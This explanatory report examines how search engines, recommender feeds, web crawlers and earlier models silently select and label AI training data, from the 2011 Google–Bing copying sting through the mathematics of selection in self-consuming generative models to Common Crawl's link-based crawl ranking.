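# Search engines, recommender feeds and earlier models as hidden labelers of AI training data

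## What does it mean for a ranking to label training data?

A machine-learning model learns from examples, and the people who assemble those examples rarely pick them one at a time. They take a search engine's top results, the popular posts in a feed, the pages that a crawler (a program that downloads the web for an index) fetched first, or whatever an earlier model scored highly. Any system that orders or scores items like this is a *ranker*. Its builders made it for another purpose, such as answering searches or keeping viewers watching, but its order determines which examples a new model receives and often which answers the model learns to give. In that sense a ranker labels training data, though descriptions of the finished dataset often don't mention it.

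A public dispute in February 2011 shows the mechanism unusually clearly. Google accused Microsoft of copying its search results and had run an experiment to prove it.

### The Bing sting

In 2010, a misspelling led Google to suspect that Microsoft's search engine, Bing, was copying its results. When someone searched for "torsorophy", Google corrected the spelling to "tarsorrhaphy", a rare eyelid operation, and listed pages about it, while Bing found nothing. Later that summer, Bing began to return Google's first result for the misspelled word without correcting the spelling, according to the summary of Google's blog post in CDRinfo's *Google Accuses Microsoft's Bing For Stealing Google's Search Results*. In October, Google found that the two engines agreed much more often, both across the top ten results and on the first result, as Danny Sullivan reported in Search Engine Land's *Google: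 Bing Is Cheating, Copying Our Search Results*.

Google then wrote one-time code that let its staff force any page to the top of the results for a given query. They invented about 100 queries that nobody would type, such as "hiybbprqag", and assigned each a real but unrelated page. The Christian Science Monitor's *Hiybbprqag* reported that the page for that query was about seating at a Los Angeles theater. Before the test, Google and Bing returned either nothing or a few poor matches for these queries. About 20 engineers took home laptops with a fresh copy of Windows, Internet Explorer 8 and the Bing toolbar. They turned on the browser's "Suggested Sites" feature and accepted the toolbar's default settings. Starting on December 17, 2010, they searched Google for the nonsense words and clicked the planted results. By December 31, some of the planted pages had begun to appear on Bing for the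 same words. In the end, this happened for seven to nine of the roughly 100 queries, depending on when Google checked.

Amit Singhal, who oversaw Google's ranking, compared the queries to marked bills in a bank, NDTV reported. Only Google's doctored list connected a theater's seating plan to "hiybbprqag". Reddit (2025) made the same comparison in a lawsuit against the AI search company Perplexity and three data-scraping firms. Reddit had published a test post that only Google's crawler could reach, and it alleges that the post's content appeared in Perplexity's answers within hours, according to The Decoder. The trap works the same way, though the allegation concerns answers to users and not training.

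Microsoft did not deny receiving the clicks. Harry Shum, the executive in charge of Bing, wrote in Bing's *Thoughts on search quality* (2011) that its ranking used over 1,000 signals. A small part of these came from clickstream data, the record of pages visited and links clicked that some customers' browsers sent back. Shum called the test "a spy-novelesque stunt". A colleague, Yusuf Mehdi, flatly denied copying in Bing's *Setting the record straight* and likened Google's method to click fraud. Search Engine Land's *Bing: Why Google's Wrong In Its Accusations* carried a fuller defense a few days later. In it, Shum and a fellow director said that Bing did not single out Google. It watched searches on many sites and treated the page a person visited next as a possible answer to the search. Other evidence outweighed this signal for common queries, but there was no other evidence for gibberish.

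Matt Cutts, who led Google's work against web spam, was not satisfied. In *My thoughts on this week's debate*, he quoted the statistician Nate Silver's point that you can't infer the weights of signals from their number, because one input could matter as much as the other 999 together.

The experiment cannot settle that dispute. Google chose rare queries because they were the easiest to test, so we can infer little about ordinary searches from seven to nine hits on gibberish. And because the engineers clicked the planted pages, the test can't show whether Bing copied Google's list or learned what Google's users click. But the engineers clicked the top result because their employer had told them to, not because they judged a theater seating page relevant. Whatever Bing learned about hiybbprqag therefore came from Google's ranking, by way of their clicks.

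### The basic terms

A *training example* usually pairs an input with the answer a model should learn to give, called the *label*. If Bing trained on its click records, the word "hiybbprqag" was an input and the theater page was its label. Microsoft never published how its ranking used the records, so nobody outside the company knows whether a model trained on this pair. For a generative model, which learns to produce text or images like those it has seen, each example serves as its own label.

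Google's search engine was the ranker. A ranker's *ranking objective* is what it favors, which was normally relevance as Google defined it, but in the sting was whatever page the engineers had typed in. The *candidate pool* is everything the ranker could have returned, here Google's whole index. Each click record preserved only one page from that pool. *Selection* is the step at which the ranker's order or score determines what enters the dataset. *Exposure* is whether, and how prominently, a person saw an item before reacting to it. The engineers could click only pages that Google showed them, such as the theater page.

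### Four routes from ranking to label

Sometimes a ranker only selects the items that score above a cutoff. Suppose a company scores a billion web pages by how closely they resemble an encyclopedia and trains a language model on the top tenth. The model learns to imitate those pages and learns nothing from the rest, so each selected page serves as a correct answer even though nobody marked it "good". Search engines make a similar selection before anyone types a query, when they choose which pages to crawl. ClueWeb22, a collection of about 10 billion pages for research on search, closely follows a commercial search engine's crawling choices, which *MS MARCO Web Search* (Chen, Buractaon and colleagues, 2024) presents as an advantage.

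With images, the search word often becomes the category. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Synthetic Noise*, queried Google's image search with the names of 100 everyday categories and 196 car models, and kept the top results. Whatever came back for a car's name counted provisionally as a picture of that car. The makers of WebVision, a set of more than two million images, did the same with 1,000 category names on Google and Flickr, as the makers of 80 Million Tiny Images had done earlier on a larger scale. Jiang and colleagues, unlike most, then paid people to check. Of 212,588 images, about 67,000 were wrong, nearly a third. (A minority of the images came from searching with a picture instead of a word.)

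People's reactions to a ranker's output can also serve as labels. Chen and colleagues sampled a year of Bing's logs and released the clicks as labels, with about 9.3 million query-document pairs in the smaller of their two training sets. Clicks partly reflect human judgment, but people judge only the results they see, and they click higher results more often regardless of merit, so researchers have developed corrections for this position bias. *Variational Bayesian Personalized Ranking* (2025), a paper on training recommender systems, describes clicks, purchases and likes as "partial and exposure-dependent observations of user preference".

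Exposure may partly explain which videos people watch on YouTube. *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (2026) examined 106 viewing sessions in which the video a person watched next was among 30 candidates. YouTube's ordering scored 0.703 at picking out that video, but only 0.509, which is chance level, at picking out a near-identical video the person had not watched. A ranker based on embeddings, which are numerical summaries of content, scored 0.762 for the watched video and 0.755 for the near-identical one. If the viewer's taste for the content explained YouTube's success, its two scores should also have been close. The gap is consistent with YouTube's earlier placement of the video having helped lead the person to watch it. The evidence is thin, because the interval around the difference runs from 0.008 to 0.272 and the sample leans toward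 videos that YouTube promoted steadily.

The clearest documented case of the reaction route comes from Microsoft, and Cutts cited it against the company. For *Learning Phrase-Based Spelling Error Models from Clickthrough Data*, Sun, Gao and colleagues (2010) needed examples of misspelled queries with their corrections. They first searched a search engine's logs for people who had retyped a failed query within three minutes and then clicked something, but these pairs were too noisy to improve the spelling model. They then used web addresses in three months of browser logs to identify clicks on "did you mean" suggestions from Google, Yahoo or Bing. The engines' spelling systems had written these corrections, and users had approved them by clicking. This method produced about 3 million much cleaner pairs, and models trained on them beat the baseline significantly.

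Finally, the ranker's own score can be the label, with no person involved. In *Can LLM Annotations Replace User Clicks for Learning to Rank?*, Yu, Bi and colleagues (2025) had the language model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct judge about 2.6 million query-document pairs, trained smaller rankers on its judgments, and compared them with rankers trained on clicks. The click-trained rankers did better on common queries and made better use of signals such as a page's authority, while those trained on the language model's judgments did better on rarer queries and at matching the meaning of query and page.

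The routes also combine. Qwen judged only documents that a search engine had already placed in its top ten, and it received them in that engine's order. Yu and colleagues kept this order because they assumed that a strong ranker had produced it and that a good input order would improve the annotations.

### Why this differs from random error and from human annotation

Random labeling errors average out in a large dataset, but a ranker's influence may not. Suppose there are 100 categories, and each image's correct label has a 20% chance of changing to one of the other 99, all equally likely. About 80% of cat pictures are still labeled "cat", and each wrong category gets about 0.2% of them. More data makes it more certain that "cat" will be the most common label for cat pictures.

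A ranker skews a collection in the same direction every time. If an image search places studio photographs of a car above street photographs, a collector who takes ten times as many top results gets many more studio photographs. The skew may persist however far down the list the collector goes, even if every label is correct.

Random errors can still reduce accuracy more than errors from image search. Jiang and colleagues compared the two by training image classifiers on sets with between 0% and 80% wrong labels. On images of cars, networks trained from scratch averaged 53.8% accuracy with random errors and 77.7% with search errors. On images of everyday categories, the figures were 58.3% and 64.9%. This is probably because a wrong search result still resembles the right thing, whereas a random error may label a truck as a goldfish. But the search errors were harder to correct. With half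 the labels in the everyday set wrong, the team's correction method raised peak accuracy by 16.3% for random errors and by only 2.4% for search errors. The experiment replaced images with wrongly labeled ones, so it did not measure the effect of a lopsided selection of correctly labeled images.

Human annotators can be just as systematically biased, but they work from instructions. Jiang and colleagues gave three to five workers a written question about each image, whether its label was correct, and the workers disagreed on 11% of the images. Yu and colleagues used guidelines with grades from 0 to 4, where 2 means basic relevance and the two highest grades also take account of timeliness and authority. Anyone who doubts a label can read the rule, ask the worker for a reason, or send the item to somebody else. A position in search results comes with no such rule. A language model acting as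 judge falls in between, because people can read its prompt and run it again, but how it weighs the instructions is much harder to inspect.

### What makes the labeling silent

Companies keep their ranking objectives secret, partly from competitors and partly from spammers. When asked about the sting, Bing's director Stefan Weitz told Search Engine Land that "we're not going to go deep and detailed in how we do it", and added that the rest of the industry did the same. A researcher who builds a dataset from search results therefore usually cannot say what the engine was favoring, even if they want to disclose it.

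A ranker's objective also changes over time. Microsoft attributed Bing's growing resemblance to Google in October 2010 to a new ranking algorithm it had released that month, along with a system for testing further changes. Clicks collected before and after such a release are reactions to two different rankers, even though both are called Bing. Chen and colleagues' labels span a year of Bing's logs, and the label file would not show a change of algorithm within that year.

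Each row in the published sample holds a query number, a zero, a document number and a score of 1. It does not record the document's position on the results page or the other results around it. From the row alone, nobody can tell whether the user clicked the first result or the tenth, or whether a better page was missing from the results.

Users may not know that their clicks are used this way either. Microsoft's privacy policy disclosed that Suggested Sites sent the company the addresses of visited pages, including search terms, but Cutts doubted that ordinary users who agreed to see suggested sites understood that their Google searches and clicks would influence Bing's ranking.

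Even a careful description of training data can credit the wrong party. Sun and colleagues explained exactly how they extracted their 3 million corrections and named the three search engines involved. They also excluded corrections that an engine had applied automatically, because the user had no chance to approve them. Yet they introduced the pairs as "implicitly judged by millions of users". Users did judge the corrections through their clicks, but a reader who saw only that phrase would not learn that Google's, Yahoo's and Bing's software had proposed every one.

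## How does a ranking's objective enter a model that never sees it?

When Google's engineers clicked the planted theater page, the click records included the page but not the reason it ranked first. Most datasets built from a ranker's output likewise contain the items without their scores. Basic probability shows why the items alone are still enough to carry the ranking objective into the model.

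### Selection changes the proportions

Suppose a candidate pool contains items x in proportions p(x), and a ranker admits each item with probability s(x). An item's share of the resulting dataset, q(x), is its share of the pool times its chance of admission, rescaled so that all the shares add up to one:

q(x) = p(x) × s(x) / Z

Z, the overall admission rate, is the average of s(x) over the pool. A cutoff is the special case where s(x) is 1 for items above the line and 0 for the rest.

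Developers usually fit generative models by *maximum likelihood*, which means adjusting the model to make the training examples as probable as possible. With plenty of data, this amounts to maximizing the average of log m(x) over the dataset, where m(x) is the probability the model gives to x. The gap between this average and its highest possible value is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* (KL divergence) between q and m. This standard measure of how far one distribution is from another is zero only when the two are identical. So the best possible model is m = q, which generates items in the proportions p(x)s(x)/Z even though s appears nowhere in its training data or procedure.

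*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025), a paper on training language models, derives a more general version. If each text is weighted in training by a positive reward, the model fits a distribution proportional to the text's original frequency times its reward. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, connect this with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training strengthens those that earn a reward. They treat passing the filter as the reward and find that ordinary training on the filtered examples maximizes a lower bound on the reinforcement-learning objective, so choosing the data is more like rewarding the behavior than it appears.

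Real models come close enough to this ideal that the effect can be measured. In *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, Mansour and Heckel (2024) took three text collections that different teams had filtered from the same web crawl by similar methods. A small classifier correctly identified a passage's collection 74.8% of the time, compared with 33.3% by chance. Classifiers trained on such collections could also tell from a language model's output alone which collection it had been trained on. When a model had been trained on several sources, the mix of sources reflected in its random output roughly matched the mix in its training data. However, the collections also differed in how their makers extracted and formatted the text, so the result applies to whole filtering pipelines, not just a ranker's scores.

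### Picking one item from several

Many datasets contain items because people chose them over others. The image generator Midjourney shows a user four pictures for each request, and the user asks for a larger version of one. The JourneyDB dataset collects these enlarged pictures, so each one was chosen over three others. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out what a model learns from data like this.

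In their setup, a chooser sees K candidates drawn at random from the pool. Each candidate has a *reward* r(x), which measures how much the chooser favors it, and a weight w(x) = e^r(x). The chooser picks a candidate with probability equal to its weight divided by the total weight of all K. This is the *Bradley–Terry rule*, extended from pairs to larger groups. It describes a noisy chooser, who usually takes the better item but sometimes takes a worse one. If the chooser is a ranker, r is its ranking objective.

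A model trained by maximum likelihood on the winners then produces x with probability

p(x) × E[ K × w(x) / (w(x) + W) ]

where W is the total weight of the K − 1 rivals, and E averages over the rivals that x might meet. The factor K is there because x could be any of the K candidates. The fraction inside the brackets is below 1, so no item's share can grow more than K-fold in one round. A small K therefore limits how strongly one round of choices can change the model.

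As K grows, the rivals' average weight settles down to the pool's average weight, and the formula simplifies to

p(x) × e^r(x) / E[e^r]

This is the basic result again, with e^r in place of the admission probability. Statisticians call this reweighting an *exponential tilt*. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) studied the same kind of noisy choice and found that the KL divergence from the tilt shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of candidates.

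Suppose the trained model's output becomes the next pool, and the chooser picks from it again. After t rounds with very many candidates, the model's distribution is proportional to p₀(x) × e^(t × r(x)), where p₀ is the original model. The usual method of training a model on people's preferences, *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, has a solution of the same form. It maximizes the average reward minus a penalty of β times the KL divergence from the starting model, and its exact solution is proportional to p₀(x) × e^(r(x)/β). So t rounds of choosing and retraining give the same model as preference training with β = 1/t, and each further round corresponds to a weaker penalty. Ferbach and colleagues found this surprising because the model in their loop is given neither the rewards nor the rejected items.

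### An example with outrage posts

Suppose 10% of the posts in a pool are outrage posts, with e^r = 3, and 90% are sober posts, with e^r = 1. A chooser who sees one of each picks the outrage post three times out of four.

With very many candidates, the average weight is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2, so outrage makes up 0.1 × 3 / 1.2 = 25% of the training data. If the model's own posts form the next pool each time, the share rises to 50% and then to 75%. The odds of outrage against sober posts start at 1 to 9 and triple each round.

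With only two candidates, both are outrage posts 1% of the time. Exactly one is an outrage post 18% of the time, and the chooser picks it in three quarters of those cases. The new share of outrage posts is 1% + 13.5% = 14.5%. The table also gives the results for four candidates, as on Midjourney, and for a chooser who always takes the higher-scoring of two.

| How the chooser picks | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
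| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noisily, from 2 candidates | 10% | 14.5% | 20.7% | 28.9% |
| Noisily, from 4 candidates | 10% | 18.6% | 32.3% | 50.9% |
| Noisily, from very many candidates | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| Always the higher-scoring of 2 | 10% | 19% | 34.4% | 57.0% |

If a ranker causes 25% of a dataset to be outrage, the dataset looks exactly like a random sample from a pool where 25% of what people wrote was outrage, so the model learns the same thing from both.

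If the rounds continue, every row of the table ends at 100%. Ferbach and colleagues prove this loss of variety in general. The average of e^r rises in each round by at least an amount proportional to its variance, so the model changes fastest while its output is still mixed. It stops changing only when every remaining item has the top reward. In the example, sober posts would disappear, while different kinds of outrage post would keep their original proportions to one another because they all have the same reward.

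A further experiment ran the loop with real images, starting from an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. In each round the generator produced 50,000 pictures, and simulated choices cut these to 2,500 for retraining. When the reward was a separate classifier's estimate of how likely a picture was to show an airplane, the generator's output collapsed toward airplanes within ten rounds.

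A second reward, more relevant to real rankers, was the classifier's confidence in its answer, whatever the class. The frequencies of the ten classes still drifted apart, because the classifier was more confident about some than others. A model can thus pick up preferences that the ranker's designers never intended, as long as those preferences correlate with the score.

### What real data can and cannot prevent

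Developers rarely train on chosen machine output alone. When Ferbach and colleagues made two thirds of each round's training data real images and one third chosen machine-generated ones, the ten classes stayed roughly equal in share. The average reward still rose before it leveled off, so the real data slowed the shift toward higher-reward images but did not remove it.

In the outrage example, suppose half of each round's training data comes from the original pool, with its 10% outrage posts, and half from choices among very many candidates. The outrage share then settles at about 37% instead of climbing to 100%. With 90% original data, it settles at about 12%.

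The original pool helps here because no ranker has selected from it. If the feed had already filtered the "real" half once, leaving it 25% outrage, the model's share of outrage would settle at 50%. A developer who adds scraped web text to stabilize a model may be adding text that another ranker has already selected.

The share of reference data that guarantees stability depends on K, the number of candidates. Ferbach and colleagues could bound the model's distance from the reference data only if the chosen items made up less than 1/K of the training mix, and they did not prove that the process converges. Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, proved that it does converge in this range, which means more than half reference data for two candidates and more than three quarters for four. Whether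 it converges with less reference data remains open for finite K. For unlimited candidates, Zhao, Fu and Pham proved convergence with much less reference data, and in the outrage example any amount above zero is enough.

Zhao and colleagues also found that, without reference data, the endpoint is sensitive to small differences in reward. If two kinds of outrage post have exactly equal rewards, both survive, but if one kind's reward is even slightly higher, that kind eventually takes over completely. A minor adjustment to a ranker could therefore greatly affect a model many rounds later.

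### When the objective does not transfer

So far the model has learned to generate items. A classifier learns only p(y|x), the probability of a label y given an input x, and selection can leave that probability unchanged.

If the ranker selects examples using only the input, it admits each one with probability s(x). This factor is the same for every possible label of a given input, so it cancels out of p(y|x). Statisticians call this *covariate shift*, meaning that the mix of inputs changes while the relation between input and label stays the same. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) illustrates it with a model that estimates a tumor's volume from a medical image. If researchers choose patients by what the image shows, the training data contain an unusual mix of images, but the relation between image and volume stays the same. If the choice also depends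 on the volume in a way the image doesn't capture, that relation changes in the training data and the model learns the wrong one.

Suppose a classifier is trained on posts from a feed to judge from a post's text whether its claim is true. Half of all posts with a certain wording are true. If the feed selects posts by wording alone, the classifier still learns that posts with this wording are true 50% of the time. But if the feed selects for something outside the text that is correlated with falsehood, and admits 60% of the false posts with this wording and 20% of the true ones, then a quarter of the admitted posts are true, and the classifier learns 25% instead.

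Selection on inputs alone, though harmless in principle, can still skew a model in practice. A simple model with limited data fits best where it has the most examples, and the ranker determines where those are. The standard remedy, which *Not Your Grandfathers Test Set* (2020) credits to Zadrozny (2004), is to weight each example by the inverse of its probability of selection, s(x). This works if the developer knows s(x) and it is never zero. A developer who collects the top results from a commercial search engine doesn't know s(x) and can't be sure it is never zero.

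It is also hard to confirm that selection depended only on the inputs. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) covers cases where the outcome is known only for people selected by an earlier decision. Its method assumes that the recorded features explain who was selected. If the earlier decision relied on unrecorded information, researchers can't detect this from the selected cases alone.

A generative model usually has no such protection, because it learns the selected distribution itself. This includes language models, even though they predict each next word from the words before it, much as a classifier predicts a label. A ranker scores the finished document, so its choice depends on words that the model has yet to predict. Suppose writers in the pool follow a neutral opening sentence with outrage 10% of the time. If the ranker is three times as likely to admit the outraged versions,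 the trained model will follow that sentence with outrage 25% of the time.

The same reasoning limits the effect. If the prompt already makes clear that the post is an outrage post, a ranker that scores all outrage posts equally has no influence on what the model writes next. The objective affects only what the prompt leaves open. (For an image generator that works from captions, selecting examples by caption alone leaves the relation between caption and picture intact, while selecting by picture does not.)

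The calculation also covers only how often a model produces something. A model trained on the posts the feed ranks highest writes more outrage, but the calculation doesn't imply that the model has engagement as a goal or would look for new ways to get it.

### Choosers who disagree, mislead or change their minds

Ferbach and colleagues assumed a single, fixed reward, and later papers relax this assumption. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (Wei and Zhang, 2025) considers a company that pays people to pick bad outputs on a competitor's platform. The choices that reach the competitor's model then reflect a mixture of two rewards, the genuine users' and the saboteurs'.

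The outcome depends on whether the two groups tend to favor the same items, as measured by the covariance between their weights. If the covariance is positive, the model still moves toward what genuine users like. If it is negative, this is no longer guaranteed, and the average reward may oscillate. In the outrage example, suppose half the choosers prefer sober posts three to one. With very many candidates, the outrage share rises from 10% but settles at 50%, so neither group's preference prevails.

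Even without malicious intent, a feed that ranks for clicks adds a second reward to its users' own, and the same covariance determines whether the model serves those users. Wei and Zhang conclude that adding real data is not enough of a defense by itself. Their proof shows that improvement is no longer guaranteed when the covariance is negative, but it does not show that the model must get worse.

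Models also learn from one another's output. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, analyzed two models that each train on a mixture of real data, their own output and the other's output. More selection by users always brings an isolated model closer to what its users prefer. When there are two models, a change in one alters the other's training data, and the other's output then affects the first. They found that under some conditions, more selection makes a model serve its own users less well in the long run.

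Preferences can change too, partly because of what people see. In Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, users' tastes drift after each round toward whatever the model now produces. Without reference data, the model can end up producing a single item, which is also the only one users want. Any item can win, depending on the starting point, and the paper's term for this is "winner lock-in".

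Wei and colleagues tested the idea on CIFAR-10. When users initially preferred airplanes, the share of airplanes rose from about 10% to more than 95% in 20 rounds. Cats became dominant instead when users initially preferred them. When 90% of the data in each round was reference data, the classes stayed close to equal whichever class users initially preferred.

These runs are better evidence for lock-in than for the role of drifting tastes. Users began with a strong preference for one class, and Ferbach and colleagues' fixed-reward model already predicts a takeover in that case. Tastes moved by only 1% of the gap per round in the main runs, and changing that rate mostly affected how fast preferences drifted. The proof covers only an item that already makes up more than three quarters of the model's output, so it does not explain a rise from 10%.

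The theorem about reference data is also far more conservative than the experiment. It guarantees a single endpoint if the chosen items are a small enough share of the training mix, which at the experiment's settings means less than one in ten billion. The experiment was stable with a share of one in ten. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their constants are worst-case, and in another run they let chosen items make up 67% of the mix. Picking reference images that favored four at-risk classes kept each of those classes above its 8% target at round 20. With evenly spread reference images at a 50% share, all four missed the target.

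Rankers change over time, as users do. With very many candidates and no reference data, the rewards of successive rounds add up, so the model's distribution after three rounds is proportional to p₀(x) × e^(r₁(x) + r₂(x) + r₃(x)). If a company stops favoring outrage, the model's share of outraged posts stops growing but doesn't fall back. To reverse the earlier rounds, later ones would have to favor sober posts just as strongly.

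### Limited models and strict rankers

The formulas also assume a model that can represent any distribution. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied a much more limited model, a linear regression that repeatedly generates data and retrains on the points a *verifier* accepts. The verifier accepts a point if it is close enough to the verifier's own prediction. Retraining can only adjust the regression's coefficients, so the model can't concentrate all its output on a few top-scoring items. Instead, the coefficients converge to the verifier's best estimate of them, including any errors in that estimate. A stricter verifier changes how fast the coefficients converge, but not their final values.

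Early rounds of retraining on filtered output can improve a model. Yi and colleagues trained an image model on only 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own filtered output. By the end, its digits looked comparable to those of a model trained on all 60,000 real examples. Without the filter, the same process made the digits much worse. A filter can therefore pass on knowledge as well as bias. But unless the verifier is perfectly reliable, the theory predicts that the gains will level off and may reverse.

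A bigger problem for this report's subject is that many rankers, including search engines, add no noise when they choose the top result. If a ranker always picks the highest-scoring of n candidates and no scores are tied, an item's share is multiplied by n × F^(n−1), where F is the fraction of the pool that scores no higher. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) derives this formula and compares it with the exponential tilt. With ten candidates, the best items become ten times as common, while an item in the middle of the pool keeps only about 2% of its former share.

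This kind of selection responds only to rank, so the size of a preference doesn't matter. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) describes taking the best of n as an exponential tilt on the logarithm of F, not on the score. Suppose outrage posts had a weight of 1.01 and sober posts a weight of 1. A noisy chooser with very many candidates would raise the share of outrage posts from 10% to about 10.1%. A strict ranker that takes the better of two would raise it to 19%, whether the weight were 1.01 or 3.

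Without ties, the KL divergence between the pool and the selected data depends on the number of candidates, n, and not on the ranking objective. It is log n − (n − 1)/n, a formula that *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) compares with exact values. The objective determines only the direction in which the data shifts. Ties weaken the effect, because a ranker cannot distinguish between items that it gives the same top score.

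Noisy choice probably describes people better than it describes search engines, but it leaves out position bias. It assumes that the chooser considers all K candidates equally, whereas people tend to favor whatever the ranker put first.

The repeated rounds also require each model's output to become the pool for the next round. When a company filters human-written web pages once and trains on the result, only the first round applies. In the outrage example with very many candidates, that gives 25% instead of 75%. The later rounds start to matter as models' posts and pictures return to the web and another ranker selects from them.

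## Which rankings choose the text that language models read?

Web text passes through several rankers before a language model is trained on it. A crawler picks the pages to download, and developers then discard most of them, usually using a classifier that scores each page. Developers trained some of these classifiers on pages that Reddit users had upvoted, as examples of good text. A page can be excluded at any of these stages, and each stage has a different ranking objective.

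### What the crawler fetches

Much of the text comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has published copies of web pages since 2008. A Mozilla Foundation report found that 64% of 47 language models had used some filtered version of Common Crawl's data (cited in Burns, 2026, *How SEOs Are Using Common Crawl's Web Graph Data*). Such data made up more than 80% of the training text for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

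Common Crawl samples the web rather than trying to copy all of it. In the talk *Common Crawl*, Nagel (2023), one of the project's engineers, says that an average monthly crawl captures 3 billion pages, which link to more than 25 billion different addresses. The crawler must therefore choose which addresses to visit.

Common Crawl has used three rankings to choose which pages to collect. Until 2012 it relied on PageRank, Google's original measure, which scores a page by how many others link to it and how highly those others score. Then blekko, a commercial search engine, donated its ranking data for 140 million websites and 22 billion pages. Common Crawl (2012) announced that the data would help it avoid spam, pornography and "the influence of excessive SEO", meaning pages tuned by their owners to rank well in search engines. For the next few years, blekko's rankings guided what the public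 archive collected. The donations later became too small to supply the crawler, and in 2017 Common Crawl switched to a measure called *harmonic centrality*, which it still uses.

Harmonic centrality measures how easily the rest of the web can reach a site by following links. For a site x, it is

H(x) = Σ 1 / d(y, x)

where d(y, x) is the number of links in the shortest chain from another site y to x, and the sum runs over all other sites. Sites with no route to x add nothing. If three sites link to x directly and four more reach it in two steps, x scores 3 × 1 + 4 × ½ = 5. Nagel's slides describe the measure as harder for link spammers to manipulate than PageRank.

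Common Crawl ranks web domains by this score and uses the ranking to limit how many addresses each can have. In 2022, the limit was up to 35 million for a top domain and 1,000 for a domain that ranked below the top 64 million or that the crawler had never seen. The crawler also looks for new pages on the top domains in every crawl, but only sometimes on lower ones. In Allison's thread *URL seeds?* (2024) on Common Crawl's mailing list, Nagel said the method was still the same apart from minor changes to weights and thresholds.

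This system has some feedback, because the links in three monthly crawls determine the ranking that guides the next three crawls. If the crawler has barely visited a region of the web, it has collected few of the links there, so sites that are popular within that region may look less central than they are.

Common Crawl warns that highly ranked domains tend to be underrepresented in its archive, because its crawler obeys sites that refuse it and avoids overloading servers. The crawler waits at least five seconds between requests to the same host (a web server name, such as en.wikipedia.org), which limits any one host to about 240,000 pages in a two-week crawl. Much of social media is missing altogether.

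Some of the skew has causes other than links. Nagel suspected that the archive contains too much English, which made up 46.6% of pages in 2022. The crawler's requests list English as the preferred language and come from a data center in Virginia, so multilingual sites may send back their English version. To improve coverage of other languages, Common Crawl now accepts lists of sites to start crawling from, supplied by volunteers and researchers. Common Crawl's *How we filtered, geolocated and categorised a donation of Arabic seed domains* describes one such list, 30,000 domains from a research institute in Qatar.

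Marketers have begun to track harmonic centrality too. A search consultant built a free tool that shows the ranks of about 18 million domains. Burns, who works for Common Crawl, suggests that one link from a well-connected site may help more than dozens from isolated ones. The idea is that a higher rank leads to more crawling, then to more presence in training data, and finally to more mentions by chatbots. Common Crawl's stated policy is to crawl higher-ranked domains more, but the effect on chatbot mentions is a guess, since Burns acknowledges that chatbots may cite famous sites mainly because those sites are authoritative. If enough marketers believe in the effect, though, the crawl will face the same kind of manipulation that blekko's data was supposed to keep out.

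### Does link rank find useful text?

In *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, Common Crawl researcher Ostendorff (2026) scored about 3 million pages from an early 2024 crawl with ten classifiers that developers use to select training text. Ostendorff then replayed the crawl, limiting it to 10% of the pages and visiting hosts in different orders.

A crawler that started with the most central hosts collected between 0.7 and 1.8 times as many high-scoring pages as one that visited hosts in random order, depending on the classifier. An *oracle*, a hypothetical crawler given in advance the share of each host's pages that will score well, collected 4 to 8 times as many. Starting with central hosts also narrowed the sample to 223 top-level domains (endings such as .com or .uk), compared with 422 for random order.

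Ostendorff found a similar mismatch in the crawl that Common Crawl actually ran. Across 5.65 million hosts, there was almost no correlation (−0.08) between how fully the crawler had covered a host and how many of its pages passed a quality filter. Ostendorff estimates that this one crawl left out 58 million good pages whose addresses Common Crawl already had. National and regional news publishers and scholarly repositories were prominent among the hosts whose pages were missed, and .uk sites accounted for 23% of the missing pages. The estimate assumes that a host's unvisited pages are as good as its visited ones.

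The experiment counts a page as good if a classifier gave it a high score, so it measures how far two rankers agree, not whether central sites have worse text. Ostendorff calls the mismatch expected, because Common Crawl set out to sample the web for many purposes, not to supply text for language models. The replay also used only pages that the crawler had already fetched, so it couldn't measure the value that central sites may have as sources of links to new pages.

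Ostendorff proposes fetching three pages from each host, scoring them, and then crawling the highest-scoring hosts in depth. At small budgets, this collected up to 7.8 times as many high-scoring pages per fetch as crawling every host to the same depth.

In *CRAW4LLM*, Yu, Liu and Xiong (2025) let a classifier direct the whole crawl. Their crawler starts from 10,000 random pages, fetches every page they link to, and scores each one for its value as training text. It then follows links from the highest-scoring pages and repeats the process until it has 20 million pages. The researchers simulated this on 900 million English pages from a commercial search engine's index, then trained a small language model (411 million parameters) on the collected pages and tested it on 23 tasks.

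The table compares the models' average scores with that of a model trained on an oracle selection, the best-scoring tenth of all 900 million pages. When a crawler collected 40 million pages, the classifier picked the best 20 million for training.

| How the crawler chose pages | Pages collected | Score relative to the oracle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most incoming links first | 20 million | 69.5% |
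| At random | 20 million | 78.1% |
| Most incoming links first | 40 million | 83.3% |
| At random | 40 million | 87.7% |
| Highest classifier score first | 20 million | 95.3% |

Choosing pages by their links did worse than choosing them at random at both sizes. The team extrapolated that a link-based crawler would need to collect 96 million pages to match the classifier-led one, which needed 21% of that number. The share rises to 48% when it includes every page downloaded for scoring, because the classifier can score a page only after downloading it.

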